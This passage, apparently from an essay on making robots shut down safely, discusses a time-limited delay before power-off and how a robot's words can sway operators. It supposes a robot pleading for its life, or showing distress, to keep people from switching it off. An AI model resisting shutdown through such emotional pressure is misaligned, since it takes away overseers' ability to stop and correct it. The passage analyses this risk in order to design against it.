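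An immediate stop can also be dangerous. A robot holding one end of a wardrobe on a staircase should lower it before cutting its power. To keep the delay from becoming an excuse not to shut down, designers could limit it to ten seconds, after which the power goes off whatever the robot is holding.

Words are the hardest thing to classify. A robot that tells a technician "If you switch me off now, the pump will stop" is giving information the technician may need, and it should be allowed to do so as long as it then shuts down. But Briggs and Scheutz found that a robot's refusals and displays of distress affected what people did. A robot that pleaded for its life whenever someone reached for the switch might stay on for years without physically resisting.
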